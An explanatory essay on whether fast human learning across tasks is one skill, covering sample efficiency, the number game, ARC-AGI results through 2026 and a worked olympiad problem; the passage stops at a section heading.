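# Do solving a maths problem, starting a new job and other fast human learning draw on one skill that AI lacks?

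## The question and what would count as an answer

People can often learn from very little experience. Psychologists and AI researchers call this *sample efficiency*, meaning how little experience (examples, hours or attempts) a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. On many tasks people need far less than machines do, and it is an open question whether this comes from one skill or several.

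Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, raised the question in his 2025 essay *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do whatever a person can.) He gave four examples. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours. Someone works out the rule behind a coloured-grid puzzle from the ARC-AGI collection after seeing a couple of solved examples. A new employee learns how to do the job. A mathematician finds the trick needed to solve a difficult problem. "Are these all basically the same skill?" Newman asked. He didn't settle the question, but he suspected that sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples, is "probably a crude label for a complex tangle of capabilities".

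If the four are one skill, a laboratory that found out how to build it would get all four at once. If they are a mix of different skills, a machine's success at puzzles is weak evidence of how it will do in its first month at an office. Some writers nearly equate sample efficiency with intelligence. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, defines intelligence along these lines, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offers it as one possible definition in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). In the same piece, he puts the training text of a leading AI model at close to a million times what a person hears and reads while growing up.

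### Measuring sample efficiency

Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow*, define sample efficiency by the amount of data a learning system needs to reach any chosen target level of performance. To apply this definition, somebody has to choose the target, when to start counting and what to count. An invented example shows how much these choices matter.

Ada and Ben are learning to recognise birds by their song, and a test scores them from 0 to 100. Ada has never tried this before and starts at 0. Ben already knows the birds of a neighbouring country, many of which sing the same way, and starts at 75. Ada halves the gap between her score and 100 with every 10 recordings she studies. Ben learns more slowly and needs 20 recordings to halve his.

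| Recordings studied | Ada's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 75 |
| 10 | 50 | 82 |
| 20 | 75 | 88 |
| 30 | 88 | 91 |
| 40 | 94 | 94 |
| 50 | 97 | 96 |

With a target of 90, Ben is more sample-efficient, needing 27 recordings to Ada's 34. With a target of 95, Ada is more sample-efficient, needing 44 to Ben's 47. If we start counting only when each of them stands at 75, Ada reaches 90 in 14 recordings, about half as many as Ben. In general, a learner who starts *g* points short of perfect and halves the gap every *h* recordings reaches a score of *T* after *h* × log₂(*g* / (100 − *T*)) recordings. A count of recordings alone therefore doesn't separate prior knowledge, which makes *g* small, from fast learning, which makes *h* small.

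We also have to decide what counts as a sample. If Ada plays each of her 34 recordings twenty times at home, we could count 34 samples or 680. Ben's 27 leave out everything he heard abroad. Patel gives a real example in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). EfficientZero, a game-playing program, would probably beat a human novice if both had two hours to practise an Atari game that was new to them. But for each step in the real game, the program plays dozens of simulated games internally. It looks quicker than the novice if we count only hours of the real game, but much slower if we also count the simulated games.

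Ben's head start is a case of *prior knowledge*, which is whatever a learner brings to a task before seeing the first example, whether inherited or learned earlier. *An inductive bias for slowly changing features in human reinforcement learning* similarly describes priors as beliefs about the structure of an environment that come from past experience or from evolution. Botvinick and colleagues explain that a learner who considers only a few hypotheses will find the right one sooner, as long as it is among them. Someone with a new smartphone assumes that it works much like the old one and is usually right. If the birds in Ben's new country had sung quite differently, his knowledge would have slowed him down.

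When a person needs fewer examples than a machine, we cannot tell from the number of examples alone whether the person has a better way of learning or just a better starting point.

### How a language model learns

Most of the machines in this comparison are *language models*, neural networks trained to predict text. Current AI assistants run on them, as do agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. A language model's output depends on its input and on its *weights*, the billions of adjustable numbers it contains. It can therefore learn either through training that changes the weights or through changes in its input while the weights stay the same.

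*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of six models, the largest of which has about 379 billion weights. In pretraining, this model learned to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. When a prediction was off, the training procedure adjusted the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. The team then continued the same training on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material.

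*Fine-tuning* means training a pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples for particular tasks. Fine-tuning the biggest K2-Horizon model used 330 billion tokens, about 2 per cent of the pretraining amount.

In *reinforcement learning*, the system makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes behaviour that scored well more likely. The K2-Horizon team trained five copies of its biggest model this way, including one for search and one for scientific reasoning. Each copy acted in an environment such as a search engine or a sandbox while an automatic checker scored the outcome. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks with checkable answers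 such as maths and code.

*Controllable AI* (2026) describes these stages as a sequence of optimisations that change the same weights, each with its own data and goal. It adds that fine-tuning on demonstrations mostly draws out and formats abilities the model already has.

*In-context learning* is a model's adjustment to examples or notes in its input, with no change to its stored weights. If a user pastes in three invoices in a company's house style and asks for a fourth, the model can copy the style at once. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) lists in-context learning among the most prominent features of large language models. The adjustment is lost when the session ends unless somebody saves the text.

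Training is slow because it has to change the weights in small steps. Botvinick and colleagues explain that large steps generalise badly and overwrite earlier learning. In-context learning is fast because it doesn't need these small steps, but it has to keep a bulky record of everything in the input. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, stores about 320 kilobytes for every token in its input, while its weights have room for about 0.075 bits per token of training data, a ratio of about 35 million to one.

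Newman's essay suggests that in-context learning may teach a model nothing new, and that examples in the input may only help it recall ideas from its training. Testing this requires material that could not have been in the model's training data, and a way to separate what it learned from the examples from what it could already do.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) supplies both. In one of its tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have deliberately obscure names. An agent that works out the naming scheme early can answer later questions with fewer queries. A strong model might do well without learning anything, so the researchers run each system twice, once with access to its earlier experience and once without. The *learning gain* is the first score minus the second. Across six domains, the best system was a language model,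 Claude Sonnet 4.6, that kept its whole history in its input. Its gain was 25.4 per cent of the improvement open to it. This counts against the strong form of Newman's doubt, since the model could not have remembered those column names from training. It is weaker evidence about new *concepts*, because learning that a column called "vrf" marks verified purchases is learning a fact.

An agent with more time also gets more chances to be lucky, so these gains need to be compared with those from repeated tries. *EdgeBench* (2026) makes this comparison by giving the model Claude Opus 4.8 a total of 12 hours on each of 17 tasks in two forms. In one, the model worked straight through and kept everything. In the other, it made six fresh two-hour attempts, and only the best one counted. The model scored 43.0 working straight through and 36.1 with separate attempts, a learning gain of 6.9 points beyond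 what repeated tries would bring.

### Two neighbouring ideas: continual learning and transfer

*Continual learning* means continuing to learn from a stream of experience while keeping what one learned before. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents on chains of professional assignments, includes both parts in its definition. People often confuse continual learning with sample efficiency, which is about how much experience a learner needs. Newman treats the two as related but separate.

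A system can have continual learning or sample efficiency without the other. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, updates the weights of its model Composer from users' reactions as often as every five hours, and checks each new version for lost abilities before releasing it. But every round uses billions of tokens of user interactions, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, so its sample efficiency is very poor. In-context learning may need only three examples, but none of the learning lasts.

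Most models do not update after release. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes an exception, a prototype by Jiajun Fan and colleagues that adjusts its own weights while in use. The researchers tested it by damaging the model and letting it repair the fault, which is quite different from learning a job. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that the weights may not need to change, because an agent can store its experience as notes outside the model and consult them later. But as the store grows, an old note can drop so far down the search results that the agent never sees it again. Patel thinks lasting skill does have to get back into the weights. Weight updates need a lot of data, and a single job produces little. On that view, a machine cannot keep learning at work until it can learn efficiently from little data.

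*Transfer* is the effect of learning one task on performance or learning speed in another. Researchers can measure it by keeping a later test fixed and varying the experience that comes before it. *AhaBench* (2026), a test for AI agents, uses this design. In a much older, classic experiment described by Botvinick and colleagues, the psychologist Harry Harlow showed a monkey two unfamiliar objects, one with food under it. The monkey had six tries with that pair, then six with a new pair, and so on through many pairs. Within each pair, the food was always under the same object, whichever side it was on. Eventually, the monkeys needed only one try with a new pair to know which object to pick.

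Anyone who saw only the last few pairs would think the monkeys were remarkably sample-efficient. In a sense they were, but they had acquired that efficiency slowly, from all the earlier pairs. Botvinick and colleagues argue that slow learning generally makes fast learning possible, in brains as well as machines. If they are right, a teenager's quick progress in learning to drive and a mathematician's sudden insight might both rest on years of slow learning, but about quite different things.

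### Three meanings of "the same skill"

Newman's question could be about a *mechanism*, meaning whether the same brain process produces the learning in all four cases. It could be about an *ability* on which people differ, so that those who learn to drive quickly also tend to be quick with puzzles, jobs and maths. The obvious candidate for such an ability is what psychologists call the *general factor*, or *g*, the statistical dimension that captures the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Or the question could be about a *missing component*, a single thing that AI systems lack and that would fix their failures in all four cases if it were added. None of these three claims implies the others, though they are easy to confuse.

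Suppose a person's score on any task is the sum of a part that comes from a mechanism all the tasks share and a part specific to that task. If the shared part varies between people with variance *S*, and the specific part with variance *P*, the correlation between two such tasks is *S* / (*S* + *P*). When everyone's mechanism is equally good, *S* is zero, so the correlation is zero, even if the mechanism accounts for most of everyone's score.

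In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, and they take longer to name blue ink when the word is "red". *Reliability and statistical power* notes that this effect is easy to detect even in small groups, but when researchers test the same people twice, the size of a person's effect the first time is often a poor predictor of its size the second time. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, trace the problem to an old split in psychology between experimenters and those who study differences between people. *Can we measure individual differences in cognitive measures reliably via smartphones?* explains that experimenters look for processes that everyone shares, and variation between people makes those processes harder to detect. Correlations, however, depend on that variation.

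Unreliable measurement also shrinks the observed correlation. By the standard formula, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.4, a true correlation of 0.8 shows up as 0.32. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* describes weak correlations between tasks that psychologists had thought measured the same kind of mental control. These weak correlations could mean that the tasks share no process, that they share one that hardly varies between people, or that the tests are too noisy to reveal a shared process.

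A high correlation can mislead in the other direction, by suggesting a general learning mechanism where none exists. If the brain had a hundred independent processes, each varying in quality from person to person, and each task used a random fifty of them, two tasks would have about 25 in common. That would give a correlation of about 0.5 between them, and every pair of tasks would correlate. Tasks may also share something real that is not a way of learning. Puzzles and mathematics could correlate because both overload *working memory*, the small amount of information a person can hold and manipulate at one moment.

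The missing-component reading is also independent of the other two. A flat battery stops a car's headlights, radio and starter motor, and one new battery restores all three, though a headlight and a starter motor work on different principles. A machine's failures in Newman's four cases might likewise have one cause, even if people handle the four cases by separate means. Equally, people might use one mechanism for all four, while a machine, being built differently, needs four separate repairs.

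### Four kinds of evidence

*Correlations across people* bear most directly on whether there is one ability. Researchers give many people several learning tasks and check whether the same people do best on each. For the reasons above, the results reveal much less about mechanisms and nothing about what a machine lacks.

*Selective damage* is better evidence about mechanisms. When a brain injury takes away one kind of learning but leaves another intact, psychologists call this a *dissociation* and take it as evidence that the two depend on different things. A single case can mislead, because any injury may impair the harder of two tasks more. The evidence is stronger if a second patient shows the reverse pattern. Even then, the two abilities may have a good deal in common, just as a car's headlights and starter motor can fail separately although both run off the battery.

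Studies of *transfer of practice* test whether getting better at one thing makes a person better at another, or quicker to learn it. If it does, the two share something, but that may be knowledge rather than a skill. A bookkeeper, for example, learns a new accounting job quickly because she already knows about accounts. A lack of transfer is harder to interpret, because two tasks can use the same ability without practice at one helping with the other. People presumably use the same memory to learn French and Korean vocabulary, but knowing the French words barely helps with the Korean ones.

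*Machines that have one ability without another* are a new source of dissociations, and the only one of the four that bears directly on the missing component. A program that solves hard maths problems but cannot settle into a job proves that the two abilities can exist separately. It does not prove that they are separate in people, because the program may have reached its answers in a different way, very often through more practice than any person could manage. Patel points out that AI has advanced faster at coding than at using ordinary websites, although success is easy to check in both. A developer can give a thousand copies of a model their own copies of the same coding problem, whereas Amazon would soon block a thousand copies that tried the same checkout page.

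## Inferring a rule from a few examples

A coloured-grid puzzle is the easiest of Newman's four cases to study, because we can count the examples and the solver needs almost no specialist knowledge. The number game is an even simpler task, in which we can also calculate how much each example contributes.

### What one example is worth

The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum described the number game in 1999. Someone thinks of a set of numbers between 1 and 100, such as the even numbers, and reveals a few members at random. The player then judges which other numbers belong to the set. Suppose the first example is 16 and the player is considering just two sets, the powers of two from 2 to 64 (six numbers) and the even numbers (fifty).

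Both sets contain 16, so the example rules out neither. A random draw gives 16 one time in six from the powers of two and one time in fifty from the even numbers, so the example favours the powers of two by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. In general, a set with *s* members produces any particular run of *n* examples with probability 1/*s*ⁿ, so the smaller set's advantage multiplies with each draw. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, it has grown to (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. Those four numbers could still have been drawn from the even numbers, but it is very unlikely that all four would happen to be powers of two.

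This calculation treats the two sets as equally likely at the start. Even numbers are a more familiar idea, so the player might begin by thinking them ten times as likely. We then multiply these prior odds by the odds from the evidence.

| Examples so far | Odds for powers of two, from the examples alone | Odds after adding a 10 to 1 prior for even numbers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 against |
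| 16 | 8.3 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 against |
| 16, 8 | 69 to 1 | 6.9 to 1 |
| 16, 8, 2 | 580 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 4,800 to 1 | 480 to 1 |

With this prior, the player still leans slightly towards even numbers after one example, but switches to powers of two after the second. Each example multiplies the odds by 8.3, so overcoming a prior of 10 to 1 against the right answer takes just over one extra example. Overcoming a prior of a million to one would take between six and seven. If the player has never thought of powers of two, no number of examples will help.

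The player also needs the prior in order to generalise. A player who went by the examples alone would always choose the set that contained them and nothing else. After a single 16, that would be the set containing only 16. After 2, 8, 16 and 64, it would be the set of those four numbers. This set has four members and the powers of two have six, so the four examples favour it by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. Nobody guesses it, because "powers of two except 4 and 32" is such an odd thing to have in mind.

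### People and a language model at the number game

*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared people with a language model at this game. The human answers came from an existing collection covering 255 sets of one to four example numbers. For each set, people had judged whether other numbers from 1 to 100 belonged to the same concept, and at least nine people had answered each question. The researchers put the same questions to o1-mini, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and averaged its answers over ten rounds.

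They then compared both sets of answers with those of a Bayesian model, which does the calculation above for a long list of possible sets. The list includes rules, such as multiples of five or prime numbers, and every interval, such as 20 to 30. To judge whether 35 belongs, the model adds up the probabilities of all the sets that contain 35. They measured disagreement using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical patterns of answers to 1 for completely different ones. On average, people's answers diverged from the Bayesian model's by 0.36, and o1-mini's by 0.56.

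Most of that gap came from sets with a single example. Shown only the number 15, people thought numbers close to 15 and other multiples of five might also fit the rule, while o1-mini mostly accepted only 15. By this measure, o1-mini needed more examples than people did. It found rules once it had two or three, and with four it was about as close to the Bayesian model as people were.

To find out why, the researchers changed parts of the Bayesian model and checked which version came closest to each set of answers.

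| Version of the Bayesian model | Divergence from people | Divergence from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| No extra credit for smaller sets | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Picks the single likeliest set | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ignores the prior and picks the set that best fits the examples | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The version with no prior matched people's answers worst and o1-mini's best. This version behaves like the player who goes by the examples alone, and given just the number 15, it picks the set containing only 15. People's answers fitted a learner who starts with sensible expectations and keeps several possibilities open. Removing the credit for smaller sets hardly changed the fit, so there is little sign here that people do anything like the 50/6 calculation. Their advantage seems to have come from their expectations about which sets are likely. But o1-mini clearly had the concept of multiples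 of five too, because it used it after seeing a second example, though not after the first.

The game has no right answer after one example, so these results measure how closely o1-mini resembles people, not how often it is correct. Refusing to guess beyond 15 could simply be caution. Bazigaran and Sohn also tried GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B, which generalised even less systematically. All four models date from 2024, and the researchers left newer ones to future work, so the experiment does not show how the models of late 2026 would play.

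### Inside an ARC-AGI puzzle

The grid puzzles do have right answers, and developers have tested almost every major model on them. Chollet introduced them in 2019 with *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a paper that defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that this definition contrasts with performance on any specific task. A chess program that beats every human would not count as intelligent on this definition if it could learn nothing else. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, told Scientific American in *AI's Achilles Heel* that each puzzle teaches a "mini skill" and then checks whether the solver can use it.

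Chollet also wanted to stop solvers from getting a head start from what they already knew, as Ben did with birdsong. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) lists what a solver needs: the idea that objects persist and that agents have goals, simple counting, and basic geometry such as symmetry and connectedness. The researchers regard all of these as innate in people. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world.

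Each puzzle has two to five example pairs, each made up of an input grid of coloured cells and the output grid that a hidden rule produces from it. The solver then gets a new input grid and has to produce its output. In one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the input contains some shapes and a few coloured rectangles, all with holes. A solver might start by comparing the first input with its output and see that the shapes have changed colour. The solver might then try to explain the new colours by size or position, but neither fits all the shapes. Then the solver notices that each shape has taken the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes, so the rectangles work like the key on a map. The solver checks this idea against the other pairs, then uses the rectangles in the new grid to colour the shapes there.

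Other puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 combine several rules. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize some coloured objects and fit them into holes of the same shape. In another, the solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, and the colour of their outline determines which side. A random guess has almost no chance of being right, because there are 10⁹⁰⁰ ways to colour a grid of 30 by 30 cells with ten colours.

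In our version of the number game, the player already had both candidate sets and only needed to choose between them. In a grid puzzle, choosing is usually easy because the solver can check whether each candidate rule reproduces the example pairs, but thinking of the right rule is hard. Inferring a rule from examples therefore takes at least two abilities, coming up with good candidates and choosing between them, and a learner could be good at one and poor at the other.

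### How well people do

People's test results are more mixed than Kamradt suggested in 2025. He said that people can pick up the rule from "maybe one or two examples", and that the human algorithm is orders of magnitude more efficient than anything in AI.

Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles for ARC-AGI-2 on 407 volunteers in 90-minute sessions. Volunteers received $115 to $150, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at test grids and got 62 per cent right, typically in a little over two minutes. The researchers then kept only the puzzles that at least two people had solved, at least in part, within two tries. They report that people solved 66 per cent of attempted grids in the final test, or 75 per cent if attempts are grouped by puzzle.

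When Kamradt told Scientific American that "the average person" scored 66 per cent, he was apparently using the figure for attempted grids. Each of the 407 volunteers saw only about 33 of the 1,848 grids, so the figure isn't an average of their scores on one test. ARC Prize also lists a human score of 100 per cent for ARC-AGI-2, which means only that at least two people solved each puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates that, in the set of puzzles ARC Prize uses to score AI models, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved it, on average. That makes the human average on this set 53 per cent or lower.

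Some of those failures may reflect how the foundation paid people. Sessions had a fixed length and each success paid $5, so volunteers earned more by skipping hard puzzles than by persisting with them. Still, ordinary people also fail quite often on ARC-AGI-1, the older and easier collection. In an independent study of 1,729 people recruited online, the average score was 76 per cent on its training puzzles and 64 per cent on its harder public evaluation set. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports scores of 97 and 98 per cent on its hidden puzzles, but from only two testers.

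Chollet and colleagues asked the volunteers about their occupation, their background in maths and programming, and their aptitude for puzzles. None of these was clearly related to how well they did. The researchers take this as a sign that the puzzles test general problem-solving rather than specialist knowledge. But the result is also weak evidence against treating Newman's cases as a single skill. If grid puzzles and maths problems drew on the same ability, we might expect people with more mathematical background to do better, and they had no clear advantage. The evidence is weak because people described their own backgrounds and different people tried different puzzles.

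### How well machines do

Language models were very bad at these puzzles for years, then improved quickly. The 2024 and 2025 scores and costs below come from Chollet and colleagues, and those for November 2026 come from ARC Prize. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
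| Late 2024 | o3 preview, less computing | 76% | – | $200 |
| Late 2024 | o3 preview, more computing | 88% | – | $20,000 |
| May 2025 | o3, medium setting | 53% | 3% | – |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, high setting | 92% | 72% | $1.04 (ARC-AGI-1), $2.74 (ARC-AGI-2) |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | – |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | – |

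The best models now match the better of the two original testers on ARC-AGI-1 and score far higher than the average volunteer on ARC-AGI-2. The November scores don't include a cost per puzzle, so the mid-2026 figures are the best guide to price. Opus 4.8 cost $2.74 per puzzle attempted, less than the $5 volunteers earned per puzzle solved.

The high scores also show that most of these puzzles have an answer that solvers can find. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* considers whether people did badly because many puzzles had several equally good solutions, which would stop any solver from scoring much above half. A prediction on the same page that no system would ever pass 95 per cent has already proved wrong.

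Much smaller systems have also caught up. In ARC Prize's annual competition, entries must run offline on limited hardware, so they cannot use a large commercial model. The winning entry in 2025 scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, at $0.20 per puzzle. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85 per cent in 2026, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries, a system built on an open language model. To find a puzzle's rule, several copies of the model work on it separately, and each writes a short program that carries out a possible rule and tests it. The system then inspects the solutions and revises the proposed answers. It scored 87.22 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard.

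The work divides in the same way in the puzzle with the holes, where the solver thinks of a rule and then checks it. A computer can check a huge number of rules, and for a while this made ARC-AGI-1 look easier than it should have. In the first competition, in 2020, the best entry solved 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles, but the entries together solved 49 per cent, mostly by searching blindly through enormous numbers of simple programs. Chollet and colleagues designed ARC-AGI-2 to defeat this method, and the 2020 winner scores 1.6 per cent on it. To do well on ARC-AGI-2, a system has to propose promising rules early, as a person does, which requires a good prior in the sense used for the number game.

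Given the same few example pairs, the best machines now solve more of the puzzles than people do. But this comparison of sample efficiency leaves out the models' pretraining, the practice some of them have had on many similar puzzles, and the number of candidate rules they try, which may be far more than a person could try in two minutes. Kamradt's claim about the algorithm in the human head could still be true if we count all of that, but the number of examples in a puzzle no longer supports it.

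### Recall or learning?

In 2025 Newman used these puzzles to support his suspicion that examples in the input only remind a language model of ideas from its training. He reasoned that if models could learn new ideas from examples, they should be able to solve ARC-AGI puzzles, and he thought they couldn't.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed the premise, replying that models trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and given plenty of computing power could already beat people on that test. The puzzles they missed were mostly either hard for people too or so large that models struggled to perceive the grid correctly. He thought models probably did about as well on ARC-AGI-2 as randomly chosen people with limited time. Greenblatt saw no sharp line between learning efficiently from examples and failing to. He thought models were worse than the most capable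 people at learning new things, but were improving at this along with everything else.

Newman wasn't convinced by the comparison with people. ARC Prize's table at the time listed a science graduate at 98 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and the best model at 75.7, and the top score on ARC-AGI-2 was 16 per cent. Newman had tried ten or twelve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles himself and recalled missing only one or two. Greenblatt replied that by "humans" he meant typical people, who got about 65 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. They disagreed partly about whether to compare models with an average person or a very good one. Newman did agree that trouble with perception might be distorting the results, and that learning from few examples is a matter of degree. But he still suspected that AI was not on course to improve at it quickly, and might be nearing a fairly low limit.

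Scores since then have removed Newman's main evidence. Models can now handle the puzzles by the standard of any group of people we compare them with. On this kind of task, they have also gone well past the low level at which he feared they would peak, rising from 16 per cent to almost 96 on ARC-AGI-2 in little more than a year.

The strong form of his memory explanation has held up less well than a weaker one. As with the obscure column names in Continual Learning Bench, no model could remember from training that three holes mean red in one particular hidden puzzle. The history of ARC-AGI-1 also counts against memory as the whole explanation. Chollet and colleagues note that developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000 between 2020 and early 2024, yet the best score on the test reached only about 34 per cent. If the puzzles mainly required recalling ideas, the extra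 training should have helped more. Scores rose steeply only when systems began to adapt to each puzzle while solving it, either by searching for a rule or by briefly training on the examples.

Small networks that have never read any text provide a more direct test. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training one from scratch on about a thousand puzzles. The training data included the example pairs from the puzzles it would be tested on, but not their answers. After an hour and a half of training on a single graphics card, the network solved 44 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 7 per cent of those in ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a larger network, also trained from scratch and still tiny compared with a commercial model, reached 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 competition. So a machine can solve a good share of these puzzles without a vast store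 of ideas from the web. We don't know how much of the large models' lead over these small networks comes from that store.

The weaker form of Newman's idea is that models can combine concepts they already have but cannot acquire new ones. High ARC scores do not refute this, because Chollet built the puzzles only from concepts he expects every solver to have. Vakde likewise notes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the network's training puzzles. But people who solve the hole puzzle aren't learning a new concept either. They already know about holes, counting and colour keys, and only have to combine them. If combining known concepts is mere recall, then people are recalling too, and the puzzles show no difference between people and machines.

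Greenblatt's view that this is a matter of degree has held up well. Scores rose through many intermediate levels, and models of different sizes score along the whole range. In November 2026, the small model Inkling 2 Mini scored 49.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, close to the estimate for an average person. His explanation for the failures is harder to assess from total scores, because better perception would have raised them, but so would better reasoning or more practice on similar puzzles.

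The improvement also did not immediately extend to every kind of rule learning. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, where the solver must discover the rules of a game by playing it. Newer models do well on both, so the ARC Prize Foundation is preparing a fourth test for early 2027. According to Faisal, it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than just new combinations of known ones. Coming up with new ideas is much closer to what Newman doubted machines could do.

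## Finding the key trick in an olympiad problem

Newman's fourth case, the mathematician who finds the trick, involves more invention than a grid puzzle does. Problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad require similar invention on a small scale. Secondary-school students in this yearly contest get four and a half hours for each set of three problems. The problems need no university mathematics, so most of the difficulty lies in finding an idea. Newman was on the US team in 1983 and 1984. Forty years later he tried a few of the 2024 problems and took notes as he worked. He described one attempt in full in *What It's Like To Solve a Math Olympiad Problem*, a post on his blog, Second Thoughts.

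### The problem and two false starts

He chose problem 3, which only about 2 per cent of contestants solved. It starts with any finite list of positive whole numbers, which is then extended forever. Each new number is the number of times the previous one has appeared so far. Contestants had to prove that the numbers in at least one set of alternate positions, odd or even, eventually settle into a block that repeats forever.

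| Starting list | What the rule adds | Every second number ends up as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 2 1 3 1 4 1 5 1 … | 1 1 1 … |
| 1 2 2 | 2 3 1 2, then 4 1 3 2, then 5 1 4 2, and so on | 1 2 1 2 … |
| 1 3 | 1 2 1 3 2 2 3 3, then 4 1 4 2 4 3, then 5 1 5 2 5 3, and so on | 1 2 3 1 2 3 … |

Newman began with a single 1 and saw why 1s kept appearing. A number bigger than any before it has appeared only once, so a 1 follows. That 1 raises the count of 1s to a new high, so a new biggest number follows. He guessed that 1 would always become the most frequent number, whatever the starting list, but he couldn't prove it. Contest training had taught him that a statement nobody can prove may be false, so he tried starting from 1 2 2. There the 2s keep pace with the 1s forever, so his guess was wrong.

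He had no plan at this point, so he proved whatever he could. He showed that any number bigger than everything in the starting list can appear only a limited number of times, that 1 appears infinitely often, and that if a number appears infinitely often, so does every smaller one. From these facts, he showed that the sequence eventually alternates between small and large numbers. The small numbers, from 1 up to some limit *k*, each appear infinitely often, while each large number appears at most *k* times. That explained why the problem was about every second number, but he still had to prove that the small numbers settle into a repeating block.

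His next idea came from a standard kind of proof. If we sort a list by swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, the number of wrongly ordered pairs falls by one with each swap, so the sorting must end. Newman looked for a similar measure of how "unsettled" his sequence was that could only go down, but he couldn't find one.

### The idea that worked

Then he remembered another standard argument. If each term of a sequence depends only on the term before it, and only finitely many values are possible, the sequence must eventually return to an earlier value and repeat from there. For example, if you start with 3 and keep adding 3 and taking the last digit, you are back at 3 after ten steps. This argument doesn't apply directly to the olympiad problem, because each new number depends on all the earlier ones, and that list keeps growing. Newman asked himself whether he could adapt it.

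Earlier he had drawn a grid showing how many times each small number had appeared by each point in the sequence, but had got nothing from it. Now he saw that each column of the grid depended only on the previous column. The sequence that starts 1, 3 shows why. Its small numbers are 1, 2 and 3. Suppose they have appeared 4, 4 and 5 times, and the latest was a 3. That was the fifth 3, so the next term is 5, and the term after that is the number of 5s so far. A 5 appears once for each number that reaches its fifth appearance, and only 3 has done so, so the term after the 5 is 1.

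| Times 1, 2 and 3 have appeared | Latest small number | Large number that follows | Small numbers that have appeared that often | Next small number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5, 4, 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 2 | 5 | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 5, 5, 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The last row is the first row with every count one higher, so the small numbers must go on repeating 1, 2, 3. The counts grow forever, but only the gaps between them affect what comes next. Newman got to the gaps after first considering the ranking of the small numbers by how often they had appeared. That idea nearly worked, because there are only finitely many rankings, but one ranking doesn't determine the next.

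To finish, Newman had to show that the gaps cannot grow without limit. A larger number cannot get far ahead of a smaller one. For instance, a number must appear a second time before it appears a third, so every 3 that the rule produces has an earlier 2 behind it. The larger numbers also cannot fall far behind. If they did, the rule would produce only the smaller ones from then on, but he had already proved that the larger ones keep appearing forever. So there are finitely many combinations of gaps, one of them must recur, and the block repeats.

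Newman thinks he took at least two or three times as long as contestants get. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, gives a tidier proof of the same kind, using towers of blocks instead of the grid. In *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (2024), he adds that the repeating section always contains each of the small numbers exactly once.

### What he remembered and what he found out

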